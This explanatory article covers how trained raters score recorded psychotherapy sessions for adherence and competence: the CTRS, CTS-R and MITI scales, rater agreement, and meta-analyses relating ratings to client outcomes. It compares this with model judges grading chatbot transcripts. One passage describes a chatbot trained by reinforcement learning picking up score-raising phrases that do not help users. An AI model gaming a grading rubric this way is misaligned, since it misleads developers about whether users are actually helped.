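# Therapist adherence and competence ratings as a precedent for grading AI conversations from transcripts

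## How therapy sessions are recorded and rated

Therapist adherence and competence ratings are scores that trained observers give to recorded psychotherapy sessions. Adherence is the extent to which a therapist uses the techniques that a treatment prescribes, and competence is how skilfully and appropriately the therapist uses them. Researchers rate sessions to check that a clinical trial delivered the therapy it was meant to test, and training programmes rate them to decide which trainees qualify. AI developers now grade chatbots in much the same way. A language model reads the transcript of a chatbot conversation and scores it against written criteria, and developers can then train the chatbot to score higher.

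Psychotherapy researchers began rating sessions some forty years before AI conversations were graded from transcripts. They have since tested whether clients do better when sessions score higher, with mixed results. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, found no significant link between adherence and adult clients' outcomes, and a small link for competence only in some study designs. The interpretation of these results depends a good deal on what the raters were scoring.

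### Why researchers began to rate recordings

If a trial finds no difference between cognitive therapy and ordinary care, cognitive therapy may add nothing, or the therapists may have done what they had always done and never delivered it. The clients' results can't show which explanation is right. A positive result is also ambiguous, because clients may have improved thanks to something that isn't in the description of the treatment. *Testing the Integrity of a Psychotherapy Protocol*, by Waltz, Addis and colleagues, therefore called for manipulation checks, meaning evidence that participants received the condition they were meant to receive. The paper said trials should show both that therapists followed the manual and that they performed the therapy competently.

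Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Aaron Beck and three colleagues published a manual for cognitive therapy, one form of CBT, in 1979 as *Cognitive Therapy of Depression*, and manuals for several other therapies followed in 1984. Garfield explains in *The therapist as a neglected variable in psychotherapy research* that manuals let researchers running trials train therapists to deliver a therapy as written, then monitor them so that they did not "drift" from it. The US National Institute of Mental Health's large depression trial trained and monitored its therapists this way.

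A rating scale followed within a year. In *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, Young and Beck (1980) explained to raters what a cognitive therapist should do, and for many items they cited the pages of the 1979 book that describe the technique. A therapist earns points for doing what Beck's group believed would help, so a high score is evidence about the therapist's conduct but doesn't show whether it helped the client. The scale "rapidly became the standard tool in cognitive therapy training", according to Gordon (2006).

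Therapists' own accounts of their sessions, though much cheaper to collect, seem to be worthless for rating their work, at least in motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that helps people voice and act on their own reasons for change. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, report that clinicians' accounts of their own proficiency were unrelated to skilled coders' ratings. They knew of no reliable way to measure the delivery of MI except to code samples of actual practice.

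### Adherence, competence, differentiation and integrity

A client might arrive in tears because her father went into hospital that morning. Her cognitive therapist might still set an agenda, review last week's homework, work through her thoughts about a colleague's email and assign new homework. Adherence would be high because the session included all the prescribed elements, but competence would be low because the therapist applied them to the wrong problem at the wrong time. Another therapist might drop the plan and spend the hour on a single technique, skilfully helping the client examine her belief that she caused the illness. That session would score low on a checklist of prescribed techniques, yet a rater could still judge it highly competent.

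Adherence and competence scores are not fully independent. Power and colleagues point out that a rater can judge competence only if the therapist shows some adherence. For example, a rater cannot judge how well a therapist set homework if the therapist set none.

A further question, called treatment differentiation, is whether the session avoided other treatments' methods. If the therapist in the first example had also interpreted a dream psychoanalytically, a checklist of prescribed techniques would not record it. Some adherence measures list only what the therapist should do, while others also list what to avoid.

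Treatment integrity, or fidelity, means delivering the treatment as intended, and it usually combines adherence, competence and differentiation. Studies use the term inconsistently. Power and colleagues call integrity less well defined than adherence or competence, and when they screened studies they mostly had to rely on the label the original researchers had chosen.

### From the recording to the score

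Raters usually work from an audio or video recording. On the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), the rater marks whether the rating is based on videotape, audiotape, transcript or live observation. A transcript is therefore an accepted basis for a rating, but a poorer one, because it doesn't capture the tone of voice and eye contact that Young and Beck ask raters to attend to. They mention a client whose anger may show only in the voice.

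Power and colleagues describe it as best practice to sample sessions at random from all phases of the therapy, so that ratings don't rest only on the therapist's favourite session or the easy opening ones. Some coding systems also sample within the session. In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) recommend a random 20-minute segment. When they tried longer segments, coders struggled to stay attentive and to form an overall judgement.

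Raters need training before their scores count. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) describes how raters were trained for a programme that taught CBT to therapists in public mental health agencies. All 31 raters held doctorates and were experts in cognitive therapy, but each still had to score five recordings in a row to within one point of a reference score on every item, and agree with the reference on whether each session passed. After that, they met regularly to discuss recordings they had all scored separately, because raters, like therapists, drift from their training over time.

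Ideally, two or more people then rate each session without seeing each other's scores. Inter-rater reliability is how closely their scores agree. Low agreement means that a score depends heavily on who did the rating. Even high agreement, though necessary, doesn't show that the scores are right, since two raters can share the same mistaken idea of good therapy. *The MIPAM trial* (Larsen, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2021) used this procedure on a small scale. Physiotherapists phoned Danes aged 70 and over to encourage them to walk more, the researchers recorded some of the calls, and two coders independently scored a random 20 minutes before agreeing on a consensus. Double rating is expensive, though, and many projects do too little of it. In the 1,264 ratings that Goldberg and colleagues analysed, only one rater scored each session.

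### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and its revisions

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), also known as the Cognitive Therapy Scale, has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6. Six cover general therapeutic skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, and pacing. The other five cover cognitive therapy itself: guided discovery, focus on key thoughts or behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework. Each even score has a written description, and raters use the odd scores for sessions that fall between two descriptions.

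On guided discovery, for example, a therapist who relies on debate, persuasion or lecturing scores 0. A therapist who relies too much on persuasion, but is supportive enough that the client does not feel attacked, scores 2. One who mostly helps the client reach new perspectives by examining evidence or weighing alternatives scores 4, and one who is "especially adept" at this scores 6. Young and Beck illustrate good guided discovery with a dieting client who ate one piece of candy and concluded that she had no self-control. The therapist asks how often she resisted and how often she gave in, she answers about 100 to 1, and she withdraws the conclusion herself. In their example of poor guided discovery, a student says he is stupid, and the therapist argues that he did well until last year and is probably exaggerating. Both therapists bring out evidence against a gloomy belief, but only the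 first gets the client to do the reasoning.

Two instructions affect whether the score can be read as a measure of benefit. Raters should take into account how difficult the patient seems. On the strategy and technique items of the Beck Institute form, they should also disregard "whether change actually occurred". Ignoring change is sensible if the aim is to assess the therapist, who should not lose marks for a client's bad luck, but it deliberately keeps the client's improvement out of the score.

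Young and Beck thought the most serious problem with raters was the halo effect, in which a rater who likes the therapist scores every item higher. To counter it, they had raters list good and bad points while listening. It is hard to say whether this works. When Goldberg and colleagues compared different sessions by the same therapist, the items fell into three groups (structure, CBT technique and relationship). When they compared therapists with one another, a single general factor was enough to account for the ratings. Good therapists may be good in all three areas, or some halo effect may remain. With only one rater per session, these explanations cannot be distinguished.

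The usual pass mark is 40 out of 66, well above the average of 31 for community therapists in the same data. That average includes sessions from before their training.

A newer version, the revised scale (CTRS-R) in the Beck Institute's *Work Sample Guide for Certification* (2022), breaks the judgements into smaller ones. It has 11 items scored from 0 to 3, each with its own yes-or-no questions. For the agenda item, the rater checks five things, including a mood check and a review of the client's action plan. A therapist who does all five gets a 2, but one who does only four gets a 1, however well they do them. A 3 for pacing requires, among other things, a session of 45 to 55 minutes. Criteria like these leave raters less room to disagree, but they produce some odd scores in borderline cases.

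British researchers developed the Cognitive Therapy Scale – Revised (CTS-R), which has 12 items scored from 0 to 6, including new ones for drawing out emotions and behaviours. Blackburn, James and colleagues (2001), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale*, state that each score combines adherence and skill. A 0 means that the therapist did not adhere to that part of the therapy, and a 6 means adherence with very high skill. A therapist can therefore score 2 either by barely using a technique or by using it throughout but badly.

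In the *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)*, James, Blackburn and Reichelt (2001) link the scale's points to a general model of expertise. A novice, one step above incompetence, adheres rigidly to taught rules, while an expert "no longer uses rules, guidelines or maxims". They reserve the top marks for skill shown in difficult sessions, such as those with an aggressive or avoidant patient. Their centre in Newcastle set its minimum standard at 36 out of 72, an average of 3 per item.

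### The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code

Motivational interviewing (MI) has a narrower aim than cognitive therapy, and its main coding system, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), relies partly on counting. The MITI grew out of an older system, the MISC. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) dates the older system to 1997. The MISC originally required three passes through each recording and covered both therapist and client. Researchers built the MITI to save time, and it scores only the therapist.

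A MITI coder first needs to know the change goal, such as drinking less. The coder then gives four global ratings from 1 to 5, starting from a default of 3. The two technical ratings are for cultivating change talk (client statements in favour of changing) and softening sustain talk (client statements in favour of carrying on as before). The two relational ratings are for partnership and empathy. As with the CTRS, coders largely disregard the client's response. Moyers and colleagues warn them not to penalise a clinician whose client offers no change talk despite the clinician's efforts.

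Alongside the ratings the coder tallies ten kinds of therapist behaviour. The unit is the utterance, one complete thought, and a stretch of uninterrupted therapist speech can earn each code only once. Questions are one kind. Reflections, in which the therapist gives back what the client has said, come in two: a simple reflection adds little, while a complex one adds substantial meaning or emphasis. The remaining codes cover affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy, giving information, persuading with permission, persuading without it, and confronting. From the tallies the coder computes two main figures:

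- reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections ÷ all questions
- percentage of complex reflections = complex reflections ÷ all reflections × 100

A clinician counts as "fair" with one reflection per question and 40% complex reflections, and as "good" with two per question and 50%. Relational ratings should average 3.5 for fair and 4 for good, and technical ratings should average 3 and 4. In 2015, Moyers and colleagues wrote that these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026), in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, still describe them as based on expert consensus, and add that several studies found clients speaking and behaving as MI theory predicts even when practitioners fell short of the thresholds.

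| Scale | What the rater scores | Points | Usual pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRS | 11 items | 0–6 each, maximum 66 | 40 |
| CTRS-R | 11 items with yes-or-no criteria | 0–3 each, maximum 33 | 22 |
| CTS-R | 12 items | 0–6 each, maximum 72 | 36 (Newcastle) |
| MITI 4.2.1 | 4 global ratings, 10 behaviour counts | 1–5 for each rating, no overall total | Separate "fair" and "good" thresholds |

### An invented exchange, scored

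Dan, an invented client, wants to stop drinking on weeknights. After nine dry evenings he drank four beers on Thursday, and he tells his therapist this proves he has no willpower. "You drank on one evening, and now the nine before it don't count," she says. "What did you do on those nine when you wanted a beer?" Dan says he mostly went running or rang his sister. "You found two things that worked, and you stuck with them for over a week. How does that fit with having no willpower?" Dan thinks about it and says he supposes he has some willpower, just not on Thursdays. "Thursdays are the hard ones," she says. "You should keep a drinking diary this week and bring it in." Dan says fine.

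The therapist earns about a 4 for guided discovery on the CTRS, because she asks for evidence and leaves the conclusion to Dan. A stricter rater might hear her second question as leading and give a 3, and Young and Beck admit that the line between guiding and persuading is often fine. Homework looks like a 2, because she does not explain what the diary is for or how to keep it. If she had reviewed last week's homework earlier in the hour, a 3 would be defensible. A rater using a pure adherence checklist would tick both items, because she examined evidence and set homework.

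The MITI coder works through the same lines one utterance at a time. The remark about the nine evenings is a complex reflection because it adds a meaning that Dan had not put into words. The therapist then asks a question, offers an affirmation that credits something specific Dan did, and asks a second question. "Thursdays are the hard ones" is a simple reflection, and "You should keep a drinking diary" counts as persuading without permission. The lines contain two reflections and two questions, a ratio of 1:1 (fair), and one of the two reflections is complex, or 50% (good).

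Those figures depend on two judgements. A coder who cannot decide whether the first reflection is simple or complex must record it as simple, which lowers the percentage of complex reflections from 50 to 0. A coder who doubts the affirmation might record it as a complex reflection, which raises the ratio to 3:2 and the percentage to 67. Over a full 20 minutes, such differences partly cancel out unless a coder consistently favours the same choice.

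### From the score to the client, and from therapist to chatbot

Neither set of numbers shows whether Dan drank the following Thursday. That is part of the outcome, which is the change in the client's symptoms, behaviour or functioning. Researchers measure it separately from the session rating, for instance with a questionnaire before and after treatment. To see whether ratings and outcomes are related, they compute a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1. At 0 the two have no straight-line relation, and at 1 they rise together perfectly. The square of r is the share of variance the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation in clients' outcomes unexplained by the ratings. A session rating is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what researchers care about, and the correlation is one test of how good a substitute it is.

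In the AI version, a model judge replaces the human rater. The judge is a language model instructed to score a conversation against written criteria, called a rubric, which replaces the rating scale. Client outcome corresponds to the user's benefit, which the transcript may not show. Supervision corresponds to reinforcement learning, a training method in which the chatbot produces many replies, each reply receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

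Supervision and reinforcement learning are the least alike of the four pairs. A supervisor discusses a few sessions with a therapist, who has other reasons to help the client and can tell when the advice doesn't fit. Reinforcement learning repeatedly optimizes the score itself, which strengthens any habit that raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone.

Designers of therapy scales already worried about points that were too easy to earn. Moyers and colleagues give no credit for "Way to go!" and generally stop counting affirmations after the first two or three in a conversation. When a coder is unsure which code to use, the rules usually favour the less valuable one. The CTS-R is more vulnerable because James and colleagues list phrases that help raters recognise collaboration, such as "Let's look at this together". A human trainee could learn to use those phrases throughout a session,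 and a chatbot could pick up the same habit in training without anyone intending it.

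## Agreement studies: how consistently raters score a session

In 1986 Vallis, Shaw and Dobson reported a reliability coefficient of 0.59 for the CTRS. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a human benchmark for a language model that rates therapy chatbots. The coefficient came from only ten tapes, and more recent figures are mostly higher. Goldberg and colleagues, for example, quote 0.84 for the community training programme whose ratings they analysed. Despite the difference, 0.59 and 0.84 could describe raters who agree about equally well.

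### The intraclass correlation

Both figures are intraclass correlations (ICCs). An ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the sessions, as opposed to differences between the raters or plain error:

ICC = session variance ÷ (session variance + rater variance + error variance)

At 0.59, about two-fifths of the variation comes from the raters or from chance.

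Suppose one rater gives three sessions 20, 30 and 40 on the CTRS, and a second rater gives the same sessions 30, 40 and 50. The ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, but with a pass mark of 40 the first rater passes one session and the second passes two. Researchers publish two kinds of ICC, one for absolute agreement, which counts the 10-point gap between the raters as disagreement and is 0.67 here, and one for consistency, which ignores the gap and is 1.

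The ICC also depends on how much the sessions vary in quality. Raters who typically differ by four points will have a high ICC if the sessions range from very poor to excellent, and a low one if the sessions are all about equally good. A trial that selects and trains its therapists carefully can therefore have a low ICC even if its raters are careful.

Averaging several raters raises the ICC because one rater's quirks partly cancel another's. If a single rater has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

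reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Assessing mentalization in practice*, raters scored 22 sessions of mentalization-based treatment, which helps patients understand their own and other people's states of mind. The lowest single-rater ICC for any part of the scale was 0.64. From that value, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.78 for two raters and 0.84 for three, which match the lowest values the study found for pairs and trios.

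The same formula raises 0.59 to 0.81 for three raters. If the 1986 figure is for one rater and the newer 0.84 is for the average of several, nearly all of the apparent improvement disappears. The averaged figure is also the wrong one to use when only one person rates each session, as in all the ratings Goldberg and colleagues analysed.

### Published figures for total scores

Across 20 studies of competence ratings, most of them for cognitive behavioural therapies, the pooled intraclass correlation for total scores is 0.82. Individual studies range from 0.42 to 0.97, and some published values for the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale are as low as 0.01, which means almost no agreement. The number of raters, their independence and the use of video rather than audio don't explain the variation between studies. Rater training and the choice of scale come closest to explaining it, but neither effect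 is statistically significant, and 20 studies are too few to rule out many explanations.

How well raters agree probably depends on how much they have in common. Gutermann, Schreiber and colleagues (2015), in *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy*, tested two scales for a treatment for traumatised adolescents. Two of the paper's authors scored 30 sessions, and every item had an ICC of at least 0.76. These raters had practised on ten other videos while refining the scales, had 46 hours of training in the treatment, and compared notes after every fifth video. Their results show that the scales can be used reliably, but raters who had only the manual might agree much less.

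Clinical expertise seems to matter less than supervision. Three pairs of raters scored the same 359 videos of role-played sessions on a German scale that combines items from the CTRS and the CTS-R. The ICC for the average of two licensed therapists' ratings was 0.72. Two psychology students with five hours of training and regular supervision reached 0.78, while two others with half the training and no supervision reached 0.66. The margins of error are wide enough that this ranking could easily be due to chance. The unsupervised students also scored more leniently than the therapists, with an average of 3.4 per item compared with 2.7, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance.

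Raters with different roles may disagree more. Martino, Ball and colleagues (2009) studied ratings of motivational interviewing in community clinics and concluded that different perspectives on the therapeutic process "are not interchangeable". They called for better training of therapists and supervisors as evaluators.

Raters can agree on whether a therapist passes even when the ICC for their scores is mediocre. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* reports an ICC of 0.61 for the CTRS raters in a Beck training programme, who all scored the same 15 sessions. They agreed on whether the therapist had reached the pass mark of 40 in 14 of the 15. Presumably most of those sessions scored well above or below 40, so a difference of a few points didn't change the result. The choice of rater matters much more for a therapist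 who scores 39 or 41.

Words such as "good" and "excellent" add little to these numbers because guidelines define them differently. *Using a Single Measure To Assess Adherence and Differentiation in Family Therapy* describes two common guidelines, and an ICC of 0.61 is "good" under one and "fair" under the other.

### Agreement item by item

Total scores hide large differences between items. Huang and colleagues had two licensed CBT practitioners score short text dialogues between chatbots and simulated patients on all 11 CTRS items, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Like an absolute-agreement ICC, it falls when one rater is stricter than the other.

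| CTRS item | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Key thoughts or behaviours | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Application of techniques | 0.35 | 0.28 |
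| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Homework is near the top for agreement because the therapist either assigns it or doesn't, and anyone can find the line in the transcript. Guided discovery is at the bottom, and Dan's invented session showed how easily two raters could disagree about whether a question was leading. Still, a correlation of 0.51 suggests that the experts ranked the dialogues in a roughly similar order. Some of their disagreement was over how high to score a given level of skill.

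Ratings of human sessions show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, two raters used a CBT scale to score the same 29 sessions. The ICC was 0.72 for assigning new homework and 0.60 for reviewing old homework, while agreement was low on the items about the therapeutic relationship. An earlier German version of the CTRS, which Gutermann and colleagues adapted for their scale, had an ICC of 0.95 for the agenda but 0.73 for the overall impression of competence.

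The agenda item had much lower agreement in the other two studies, at 0.55 in Norway and 0.46 for the chatbots. The Norwegian raters also reached only 0.25 on the mood check and 0.12 on brief summaries, although both are easy to hear on a recording. This is probably because competence items rate how well the therapist did something, and raters who agree that a mood check took place can still disagree about its quality. In the Beck Institute's example for the CTRS, a therapist who sets a very good agenda without establishing priorities earns a 5. Deciding whether an agenda is "very good" takes much more judgment than deciding whether the therapist established priorities.

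Raters agree more easily when they are asked only whether something happened. Gutermann and colleagues had raters record which of the treatment's 44 interventions occurred in each session, and the raters agreed 99.2% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates their consistency, because most interventions occurred in only a few of the 30 sessions, so raters could have agreed most of the time just by marking every intervention absent.

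The behaviour counts in the MITI probably divide in the same way. Questions are easy to recognise, but telling a complex reflection from a simple one takes the kind of judgement that Dan's percentages depended on.

Clearer wording can help with part of this. *The revised cognitive therapy scale (CTS-R)* (Blackburn et al., 2001) describes the British revision as an attempt to remove overlap between items, define them more clearly and improve the scoring system. Overlap is a separate problem, because raters who can't tell two items apart will tend to give both the same score.

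### Whether 11 items measure 11 skills

Researchers use factor analysis to look for overlap between items. It finds groups of items, called factors, whose scores rise and fall together, and assumes that the items in each group reflect a common quality. The designers of the CTRS expected two factors, general therapeutic skills and cognitive therapy skills. Vallis and colleagues analyzed 90 recordings and instead found one factor that combined items from both halves of the scale, which they called "overall cognitive therapy quality", and a second made up of agenda, pacing and homework. However, the recordings came from only nine therapists, and the analysis treated all 90 recordings as unrelated observations.

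Goldberg and colleagues had ratings of 413 therapists, enough to separate differences among one therapist's sessions from differences between therapists. The earlier study had mixed the two. Across sessions by the same therapist, the rated items formed three groups. The structure group contained agenda, feedback, homework and pacing, so a therapist who skips the agenda one week is also likely to skip the homework that week. For differences between therapists, adding more factors to the single general one produced no groups that made sense.

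Some items follow that single factor much more closely than others. Collaboration has a loading of 0.98, where 1 would mean that the item tracks the factor perfectly, and understanding has 0.95, while feedback has 0.47 and homework 0.44. The factor that distinguishes therapists on the CTRS therefore shows up most in items that call for a judgement about the relationship. This is consistent with a halo effect, but also with a real skill at working with people that has little to do with assigning homework.

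The CTRS has an internal consistency of 0.94 out of a possible 1, which means that scores on its items are closely related. Although test designers usually welcome such a high figure, it doesn't show that raters judged each item separately. A rater who formed one impression in the first five minutes and scored all 11 items from it would also produce a high figure. Raters also have trouble separating adherence from competence. Gutermann and colleagues cite two studies in which the two scores correlated at between 0.63 and 0.69, so they shared 40% to 48% of their variance.

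The CTRS doesn't measure 11 separate skills. The three groups may be useful to a supervisor discussing a particular session, but they may not appear in other samples. A separate analysis of 1,298 sessions by 355 community clinicians found one structure for adult clients and another for children, and neither matched the earlier results. For comparing therapists, the evidence supports using little more than the total score.

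### How much of the score belongs to the therapist

Even a perfectly reliable rating of one session might poorly predict the rating of the therapist's next session. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, differences between therapists accounted for only 12% of the variation in total scores. They accounted for 4% of the variation on the agenda item and 21% on interpersonal effectiveness. The rest was variation among sessions by the same therapist, and Goldberg and colleagues suggest that it may be "some sessions, rather than some therapists" that demonstrate competence.

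The 12% is probably too low for therapists whose skills have stabilized. The therapists studied were learning CBT, and their average score rose from about 20 before training to 39 at the six-month follow-up, so some of the variation within each therapist reflects improvement. Some of it also comes from rater error.

Still, this is a problem for anyone who certifies therapists from one or two recordings. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to sessions as well as raters. Each therapist in the sample had about three sessions. With a therapist share of 12%, the average of three sessions would have a reliability of 0.29 as a measure of that therapist. Reaching 0.80 would take about 30 sessions.

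A US trial of treatments for cocaine dependence provides estimates that don't depend on a group of trainees. Independent judges rated recordings of three treatments, including cognitive therapy with 103 patients. Researchers calculated that a dependable score for a therapist's work with one patient required about five to ten sessions, while a score for the therapist overall required four to 14 patients, depending on the treatment. An analysis of 543 recordings of CBT for anxious young people also found that at least ten sessions per patient were needed, whereas studies of competence ratings have usually scored one.

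Some of the variation between a therapist's sessions comes from the client. Imel, Baer and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual influence in therapist competence and adherence to motivational enhancement therapy*, studied a form of MI in a large trial with people seeking treatment for substance abuse. Adherence and competence varied at least as much among one therapist's clients as between therapists. The client's motivation at the beginning of the session and the number of days on which the client used drugs or alcohol during treatment predicted the ratings, but the initial severity of the client's addiction did not do so consistently.

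This complicates any later comparison of ratings with outcomes. A client who arrives eager to change gives the therapist plenty to reflect and affirm, and might well have improved with a mediocre therapist. Her therapist gets a high rating and she gets better, though neither caused the other. Unreliable rating is not an obvious explanation, because Martino, Ball and colleagues (2008) found that observers in the same trial rated MI reliably. The raters were agreeing on scores that partly reflected the client.

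To allow for this, raters using the CTRS are supposed to take the patient's difficulty into account, and Gutermann and colleagues had their raters score difficulty and commitment separately. Raters seem able to agree on how difficult a patient is. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* cites an ICC of 0.75 for a single item on patient difficulty. It is much less clear that raters know how much to adjust a score for a difficult patient.

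### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to. Two people with stopwatches could agree almost perfectly on how long a therapist spoke, but their agreement wouldn't show that therapists who talk more are better.

Studies comparing session ratings with clients' outcomes have had mixed results. In the social anxiety study, competence predicted outcome, as rated on a scale that had an ICC of 0.81 in earlier work. Gibbons, Carroll and colleagues (2010) judged their MI scale a valid measure of adherence and competence, and found that higher scores were associated with increases in clients' motivation but not with treatment outcome. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, competence on the CTS-R was not associated with outcomes for depression and anxiety.

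Random error in competence ratings weakens any correlation with outcome, so a null result is weak evidence that competence is unimportant if the raters barely agree. Researchers sometimes correct for the weakened correlation statistically.

Improving reliability can also make a measure less valid. Huang and colleagues wanted a stable reward for training their chatbot, so they kept only the nine CTRS items on which their experts agreed at least moderately, and dropped guided discovery and the application of techniques. That is a sensible way to remove noise, but therapists score well on guided discovery by letting the client do the reasoning, and a chatbot trained on the other nine items gets no direct credit for doing this.

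## Correlational studies: whether higher ratings go with better outcomes

Four meta-analyses have pooled studies that correlate session ratings with clients' improvement, giving larger studies more weight. They consistently find almost no overall relation between adherence and outcome in adults. For competence, their average correlations range from 0.03 to 0.24, so a reader who saw only one of them might conclude either that a therapist's skill is irrelevant or that it matters a fair amount.

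A positive correlation between ratings and outcomes is the minimum one would want if ratings are to serve as a proxy. Even a solid correlation wouldn't prove that raising a therapist's score helps clients, because the researchers in these studies only observed what therapists did and didn't change it.

### Four meta-analyses

The earliest of these meta-analyses, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber's *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (2010), covered 36 studies, mainly of adults, with 32 results for adherence and 17 for competence. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence. Neither was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily produce averages of that size. One explanation Webb and colleagues offered is that adherence and competence have little to do with whether symptoms change. But the individual results varied more than chance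 would explain, and the researchers warned against relying on the averages.

Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) looked only at CBT and found seven studies. Power and colleagues report that competence in these studies had a significant correlation of 0.24 with outcome, rising to 0.38 for depression, and that adherence again had no significant correlation with outcome.

The pattern was reversed for young people. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies of clients aged up to 21, half of them treated for behaviour problems, including offending. Adherence had a small but significant correlation with outcome (0.096). The correlation for competence, based on only nine results, was 0.026 and not significant.

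Based on the average correlation, adherence accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how the young people fared. Yet 24 of the 29 studies that tested adherence reported a significant relation with at least one outcome. Such a count can make a weak relation look strong, because a study that measures several outcomes has several chances to find a significant one.

Collyer and colleagues also left out unpublished dissertations, where null results often end up. They found no statistical sign of publication bias, but with so few studies the test could easily have missed it. When they recalculated the average assuming moderate bias, it fell to 0.07, and assuming severe bias, it fell to −0.19. The second figure is a stress test rather than an estimate, but it shows how fragile the positive result is.

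The largest of the four is the 2022 review by Power and colleagues, which covers 62 studies of adults. It includes only studies in which trained raters scored recordings or transcripts of real sessions. Most of these studies treated every client as a separate observation, even when several clients had the same therapist. Among those studies, the correlation for adherence was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from −0.03 to 0.16. The correlation for competence was 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26). In a smaller group of studies that accounted for clients sharing a therapist, both correlations were close to zero.

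| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Adherence (r) | Competence (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 36, mainly adults | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | 7, CBT only | Not significant | 0.24 (significant) |
| Collyer and colleagues | 35, young people | 0.10 (significant) | 0.03 |
| Power and colleagues, clients treated as separate | 28 for adherence, 27 for competence | 0.06 | 0.17 (significant) |
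| Power and colleagues, shared therapists allowed for | 7 for each | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A 2025 meta-analysis, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, compared humanistic therapies with other kinds and found that differences in adherence did not help explain which did better.

### What a correlation of 0.17 means for clients

The square of 0.17 is 0.029, so competence ratings and outcomes share 2.9% of their variance. That number is hard to picture. Suppose instead that ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves, and pick two clients at random. The chance that the client with the higher-rated therapist also has the better outcome is

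chance = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. At 0.17 the chance is 55%, where a coin toss would give 50%. At 0.03 it is 51%, and at 0.38, the highest average in any of the four meta-analyses, it is 62%. The same formula works for groups. Of 100 clients whose therapists scored above the median for competence, about 55 would do better than the typical client, compared with about 45 of 100 whose therapists scored below it.

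A gap of ten in every hundred clients might well matter to a health service that treats thousands, if competence caused it. But the relation is close to useless for judging single conversations, because someone who assumed that the higher-scoring of two conversations had helped more would be wrong 45% of the time.

Disagreement between raters lowers the observed correlation only slightly. Dividing 0.17 by the square root of 0.82, the pooled reliability of competence totals, gives 0.19. This corrects for raters scoring the same session differently, but not for sessions that nobody rated. In the studies that Power and colleagues pooled, raters had scored on average about a third of each client's sessions.

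Power and colleagues cite an estimate that differences between therapists account for about 5% of the variation in clients' outcomes. If competence were a fixed quality of the therapist, its correlation with outcome could therefore not exceed the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. Any correlation well above that has to come partly from differences among clients of the same therapist. Some of those differences may reflect how well the therapist worked with each client, and others may arise because an easy client makes a therapist look good, as Imel and colleagues' results on client motivation suggest.

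### Why the averages differ

Power and colleagues were stricter than Webb and colleagues about what counted as a measure. They excluded studies from the 1980s and 1990s that had used stand-ins for adherence or competence, such as how often a psychodynamic therapist interpreted the client's feelings towards the therapist. These exclusions don't explain why the competence figure rose from 0.07 in the earlier review to 0.17 in theirs. When Power and colleagues put back nine results that the earlier review had included, competence stayed at 0.17 and adherence fell from 0.06 to 0.05.

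They also suggest that newer scales and better rating procedures have revealed a relation that older studies missed. If so, recent studies should report larger correlations. Only one of their analyses showed this, an analysis of adherence in eight samples. The idea is reasonable, but their data give little support for it in the case of competence.

The mix of therapies probably explains more of the difference between the averages. Power and colleagues analysed 13 CBT samples separately and found a correlation of 0.21 between competence and outcome, close to the 0.24 that Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues found in their seven studies. An average over all therapies depends on how many CBT studies it includes. Power and colleagues had 39 results for competence, more than twice as many as Webb and colleagues, and over half of those in the main analysis came from CBT or cognitive therapy.

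The review of young people differs in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Nearly half of its studies were of family therapy. One family therapy, multisystemic therapy for antisocial adolescents, has considerable evidence linking adherence to outcome. In more than half of the adherence studies, therapists, supervisors or clients judged adherence, with no independent observer. That doesn't seem to have produced the result, since the correlation was at least 0.10 in the studies that used observers and only 0.04 in those that relied on clients alone.

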